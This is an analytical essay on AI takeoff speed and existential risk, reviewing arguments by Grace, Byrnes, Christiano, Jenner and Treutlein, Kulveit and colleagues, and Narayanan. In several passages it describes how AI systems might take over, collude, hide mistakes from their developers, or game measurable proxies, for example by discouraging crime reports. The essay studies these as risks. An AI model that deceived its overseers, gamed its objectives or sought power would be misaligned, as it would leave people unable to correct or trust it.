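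He expects that once a system built on this core does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence will take between zero and thirty person-years of further research, and at most about two calendar years. A feedback loop could shorten this period, but his forecast does not depend on one. He thinks such a system might need no more computing power than a single gaming graphics card. He replies to those who expect a slower transition that they need to name the obstacle that would keep such a system from improving, and he can't think of one.

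Human brains prove that some physical system can learn this way, but not that only a few person-years of work separate a feeble version from an overwhelming one. Byrnes offers these numbers as guesses. He concedes that technologies with great profit potential rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have happened many years earlier, though he gives counterexamples such as wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. AI Impacts similarly responds to the idea of a single algorithm for intelligence by noting that people have invented many simple things, and large jumps have still been rare.

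Byrnes's forecast also relies on language models falling short. In the interview with Liron, he said he should not have predicted that they would "plateau", since they keep improving, and admitted that he would have guessed earlier that they would achieve less. He still expects them to remain below the human brain in some respects. The more they can do before anyone finds his simpler core, the smaller the jump would be when someone does. Byrnes offers a way to fill the gap Grace identifies, but someone who doesn't already share his view of the brain has little reason to accept his timetable.

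### How wide is the human range?

If the abilities of all humans are close together, AI might go from the level of a poor performer to beyond the best in very little time. AI Impacts mentions, as a reason to expect this, that modest differences between human brains seem to go with large differences in the ability to devise new theories in physics. Christiano thinks his point about evolution also applies to these differences, though less strongly, because evolution came closer to selecting for technical ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

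Grace uses chess to argue that the human range can be wide. The best players are about 2,000 rating points above the worst, which corresponds to odds of about 100,000 to one in the stronger player's favor. By rough estimates, amateurs are between 400 and 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. Programs reached amateur level in the 1950s, around when research began, and took about four more decades to reach world champion level, in 1997.

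One commenter objected that chess ratings reflect practice more than general intelligence. The commenter cited research in which most measures of cognitive ability correlated with chess performance at about 0.24. Such a measure accounts for only about 6% of the variation in chess skill (0.24 squared). The objection succeeds against any claim that general intelligence varies as widely as chess skill, but it does not change how long programs took to go from amateur to champion.

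The four decades measure how fast researchers improved chess programs, but a single program can improve much faster. AlphaZero, a later program that learned by playing against itself, went from random moves to superhuman play in one training run. Crossing the human range through decades of research gives the world decades of warning, while crossing it in one training run gives almost none unless earlier programs were already nearly as good, as they were in chess.

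For general ability, it is hard even to say when AI enters and leaves the human range. AI Impacts gives the example of a self-driving car, which may be far better than a person at noticing bicycles by the time it handles every situation as safely as a person. An AI that at least matched humans at everything would likewise be far ahead of them at many things. Models showed this unevenness in METR's 2026 tests, where they did much better on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks requiring judgment. Grace adds that the human standard rises as people get better tools. An AI that makes pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist using the AI tools of late 2022.

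*Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that people can fill in for the skills an AI lacks. A model that writes excellent code but has poor judgment is already valuable to a programmer with good judgment, so much of its value comes before it gains the last missing skill. This weakens the case that uneven abilities favour a jump, with the last skill suddenly making all the others useful. That could well happen with an animal, because it has to survive with whatever abilities it has.

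## Does the danger depend on fast growth?

Grace's doubts about speed weaken the basic case's rapid route to catastrophe but not its gradual one.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability of a fast takeoff, F the risk of catastrophe if takeoff is fast, and S the risk if it is slow. The overall risk is then:

pF + (1 − p)S

Suppose someone is 90% confident of a fast takeoff, reads Grace, and drops to 30%. If the risk is 60% under a fast takeoff and 20% under a slow one, their estimate of the overall risk falls from 56% to 32%. If the risk under a slow takeoff is 50% instead, their estimate only falls from 59% to 53%. These numbers are made up to illustrate that doubt about speed is reassuring only to the extent that a slow takeoff is safer than a fast one.

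### Why a slow transition might help

Grace gives her main reason for thinking slower growth is safer just before her section on speed. There she asks how much "cognitive labor", or useful thinking, AI will do in total. She thinks AI systems probably can't take over the world if together they are only slightly more capable than von Neumann, but probably can if they are as capable as a million human civilizations. It also matters how much of this thinking serves the systems' own goals, since an AI that works for customers has to spend much of its effort on what they want.

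Grace expects that if advanced AI does little of the world's thinking for a long time at first, people would probably avoid immediate death and have a better chance of controlling a slow grab for power. In her sketch of such a world, several decades pass before AI does most of the thinking, and by then people have had plenty of practice dealing with its attempts to gain power.

The sketch depends heavily on those decades. If AI starts with 1% of the world's thinking and human thinking stays constant, AI labor has to grow 99-fold to reach half. This takes 33 years if AI labor doubles every five years, but less than seven if it doubles every year. If it tripled each year, roughly in line with the recent growth in computing capacity, AI would go from 1% to half in about four years, even if no system became more intelligent. Slow growth in intelligence therefore doesn't guarantee the long period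 of scarce AI that Grace finds reassuring.

In *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Grace described other advantages of having more time. People would see more problems arise, or get hints of danger, while they could still respond. Researchers would also have longer to work on alignment, which means getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. She added that abrupt progress is itself risky because it can suddenly give one party, human or AI, much more control than everyone else.

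### An argument that leaves out the pace

In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) answered much of the essay in detail but declined to go point by point through the part that includes speed. They thought this part was mostly about whether an AI slightly more capable than one person could overpower humanity. In their view, the important point is that people will keep building more capable AI until some of it can do so.

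They expect this because some things people want, such as preventing all diseases, are very hard to achieve. Competition makes other goals harder over time. If one political party uses AI to place advertisements extremely well, its opponents need an AI that can win an election against that AI. Eventually, people will want AI to do things harder than disempowering humanity, and an AI that can do them will be dangerous if its goals are bad.

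This conclusion depends on what people learn as AI improves, not on how fast it improves. Jenner and Treutlein agree that people mostly won't build systems they know will turn out badly, but they worry that trial and error will fail anyway. People might not notice that outcomes are getting worse, or safety methods might work until AI reaches some level of ability and then suddenly fail. A slow takeoff allows more rounds of trial and error, which helps a lot if each round exposes mistakes but very little if the AI has learned to hide them.

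The word "eventually" may also exaggerate the danger. Jenner and Treutlein asked whether humanity would ever be permanently safe from AI. A commenter replied that permanent safety isn't necessary, because the yearly risk could fall quickly enough to keep the total risk below certainty. For example, a constant risk of 1% a year adds up to a 99% chance of catastrophe within 500 years. If the yearly risk instead starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total over all future time is about 14%. Jenner agreed that this was a weakness of the response.

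Another commenter objected that the ability AI needs to take over will rise as people get better at controlling AI and use some systems to keep others in check. The commenter compared this to weapons. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire started with 168 soldiers, and a far smaller modern force could probably defeat it. Yet no single soldier today can take over even a small city, because other people have modern weapons too. The commenter thought the outcome would depend on whether AI systems colluded.

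Jenner admitted that the response had not addressed this well. He expected AI to improve much faster than people's ability to deal with it, so he thought the important question was whether AI could keep other AI in check, which nobody yet knew how to arrange well enough. He also thought it very unlikely that AI systems would keep working within human society after a fast takeoff. The hope that they will therefore justifies less optimism the more likely a fast takeoff is. If the probability is 30%, for example, that hope can apply to at most the other 70% of cases.

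The limit applies only to this hope, since a fast takeoff could also go well if the AI has good goals. Jenner added that he did not have an airtight argument that the probability of a fast takeoff is close to 1, so he and Grace hardly disagree about speed. The commenter was also skeptical of a takeoff lasting less than about six months, but worried that society might adapt too slowly even with years of clear warning.

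The commenter who raised the point about falling risk thought Grace's essay contained good arguments that things would go fine if takeoff were slow. Jenner replied that he hadn't seen any. He was mainly unsure how much a slow takeoff would help, because AI could still deceive people or pursue whatever was easiest to measure. Jenner is right about the essay, since Grace writes that a slow transition would improve humanity's prospects, and they could improve but still be poor.

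Byrnes, commenting on Grace's essay, went further and said he wasn't even confident that a slow takeoff is less risky than a fast one. He didn't argue for this directly, but he said elsewhere in the comment that the more groups build advanced AI, the more likely one of them is to build a system that tries to control everything. A slow takeoff would give more groups time to catch up with the leader. It would also give everyone more time to prepare defenses, but Byrnes doubts that cautious, well-behaved AI would do what is needed to stop a ruthless one. If the risk is about the same under slow and fast takeoffs, Grace could be entirely right about speed without changing the estimate of overall risk.

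### Losing control without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. Christiano described one way in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI developers can train a system to pursue anything they can measure, but many things people care about are hard to measure. It is easier to count reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to tell whether someone has been persuaded than whether they understand. While AI is weak, pursuing the measure usually helps with the real goal. A stronger AI finds ways to improve the measure without helping with the goal, for instance by discouraging victims from reporting crimes. People can choose better measures, but they increasingly rely on the same kind of AI to tell them whether things are going well.

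Jenner told the commenter who had made the comparison with weapons that he would rely on this story for a compact argument about AI risk. It doesn't require AI systems to break the law openly or be good at conspiring. People would still own the economy on paper, but find it harder and harder to get what they want from it. The commenter wasn't sure this would be worse than the present, since companies and governments already outwit individuals fairly often, yet most people are much better off than people were in the Stone Age, when individuals had more direct control. Jenner answered that pursuing imperfect measures may help up to some point and do harm beyond it.

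Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason to expect such a turning point. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to take part, and that this need disappears as AI replaces people.

Taxes show how this could work. A government funded by taxes on wages has a strong interest in keeping its citizens healthy, educated and fairly content. When companies replace their staff with cheaper AI, more of the government's revenue comes from AI profits, and it depends less on its citizens and more on those companies. The companies can then use their profits to influence laws and public opinion to favor further replacement. A company that keeps its human staff on principle loses business to competitors that don't. Voters could object, but AI may also be producing their news and entertainment, and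 even keeping them company. Each change makes the next one harder to resist, and Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible.

This scenario requires only that AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most of what society needs done. AI systems don't have to coordinate in seeking power, and their abilities don't have to jump suddenly. In this respect, the scenario is easier to believe than the gradual route in the basic case, where AI wins power through its far greater intelligence.

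Grace argues against that version of the gradual route elsewhere in her essay. She sees no good reason to think an advantage in intelligence always outweighs money, allies, social standing and trust. AI systems may have no right to own property, and their owners may receive the pay for their work. If AI is only slightly better than people who use AI tools, human control would erode more slowly, and governments could counteract the erosion by subsidizing human involvement.

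Her point about property is a good reply to the idea of an AI getting rich and powerful by itself, but a poor one to Kulveit and colleagues, because a government could stop depending on its citizens even if human shareholders received all the profits. Subsidies are more promising, as long as citizens demand them while governments still need their work and taxes. A slow transition would leave more time for this, although people may find a slow loss of influence easier to ignore.

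Grace raised a similar worry in the 2023 interview, while discussing why corporations haven't destroyed humanity. Corporations are in many ways more capable than individuals and don't quite share human goals. One answer, she said, is that they are destroying humanity, but so slowly that it hasn't happened yet. AI would speed this up by letting them put much more thinking into finding loopholes. Jenner and Treutlein agreed that competition could lead to very bad outcomes in the long run, but expected this to happen far more slowly than AI improves, if at all.

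### The case for adaptation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect gradual change, but they are much more hopeful. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without behaving like a separate species. A technology can be normal in their sense and still have enormous effects, and Narayanan has since compared the likely scale of AI's effects to that of the industrial revolution.

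In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to AI researchers, Narayanan (2026) applies the history of earlier technologies to AI. Discovering the principles of electromagnetism did not change the economy until people had developed useful products and then reorganized their work around them. He concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

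If this is right, people could have time to adapt even while AI improves very quickly, because its effects on most of the economy would arrive more slowly than the improvements. This is somewhat reassuring about jobs, and about the slow loss of influence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. It is less reassuring about the rapid route, because a hostile AI that could break into computer systems could act before hospitals and law firms had reorganized around AI.

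Narayanan thinks his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI begins to improve itself. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Grace's argument can't justify his lack of worry, because very fast growth could still happen even if we have no strong reason to expect it.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI, rejects more of the framework. Its *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan's own field gives this view some support. He said in the keynote that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt. Their use of AI could speed up AI progress, so slow adoption by lawyers and journalists would do little to restrain a feedback loop.

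Narayanan differs most from Kulveit and colleagues over whether people can keep control by choosing to. Narayanan urged researchers to set clear boundaries on the work they hand to AI, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace people who do so. Both could be right about different fields, since a profession that licenses its members can enforce a boundary more easily than a company whose competitors are free to ignore it.

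### How worried Grace is

Grace calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern in her essay but does not put a number on it. Ege Erdil, who led the work on returns to research in chess software, criticized the essay in a recorded conversation with Ronny Fernandez. He thought it would not convince anyone who already expected a very fast takeoff, because it didn't really argue against one. He is largely right. Grace's section could persuade someone who expects a fast takeoff because of the two arguments she discusses, but not someone like Byrnes, who has his own theory of how intelligence works. Erdil thought it unlikely that one person would build a world-conquering AI in a basement, and said he was less worried than Grace, though not because of her arguments.

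He also complained that she often writes that something may not be true without saying how likely it is, so a reader can't tell whether to give the claim a probability of 10% or 90%. Fernandez replied that Grace was answering people like him, who put the chance of catastrophe at 60%, 70% or higher if people build AGI. For people that confident, a list of unsupported steps is useful even without numbers. It is much less useful to someone who starts at 10% and wants to know whether to move to 5% or 20%.

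In a 2023 talk, Grace guessed that about 28% of AI thinking would belong to agents, meaning systems that pursue goals of their own. If they spent half of it on those goals, and half of the goals were bad, 7% of AI thinking would go to bad ends. Agents might also control a fifth of the remaining 72%, which adds another 7%. In a fuller version of the model, which also estimated how much thinking goes to good ends, bad ends received more thinking than good ones in 27% of possible worlds. She lowered this to about 18% because agents with different bad goals would get in each other's way and humans would still own other resources. Her total, including other kinds of AI catastrophe, was 19%.

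Grace stressed that she had made up the inputs and might change the total the next day. The calculation is still informative because it has no term for the speed of takeoff. She assumed that AI would at some point do far more thinking than people, and asked who would control it. Her doubts about speed therefore don't lower her estimate.

In the Hear This Idea interview later that year, she said she would perhaps go higher than 19%, though this might just be "visceral fear". She had assumed that people would try to make things go well, but the pandemic made her less sure. She would have expected nearly everyone to wear good masks almost immediately, and many people never did. Asked about AI that improves itself, she called very fast progress "a pretty real concern", especially through a feedback loop. This is compatible with her essay, because a possibility can be worrying even if nobody has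 shown that it is likely.

She also supported slowing AI down and had signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. But she saw that a pause could backfire if companies stopped releasing models while chips kept getting cheaper, because the next model could then be a bigger jump and come with less warning.

*AI Probability Trees*, a later interview, gives a rough idea of how valuable Grace thinks extra time is. She gave a 50% chance that by 2040 AI tools would let a government department run with a hundredth of its staff. She gave 70% to agents controlling most such tools, 90% to those agents achieving their goals, and 50% to most of the resources under AI control serving bad goals. Together these multiply to about 16%. The estimate for bad goals deserves little weight, because she first said 25% and raised it when the overall result seemed too low.

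She then gave a 25% chance that policy would delay AGI by ten years, and guessed that such a delay would reduce the harm by 30%. The possibility of a delay therefore lowers the total only from about 16% to 15%. A later start has some of the same advantages as a slower takeoff, though the two are different, and Grace guessed that most of the danger would remain even with ten extra years.
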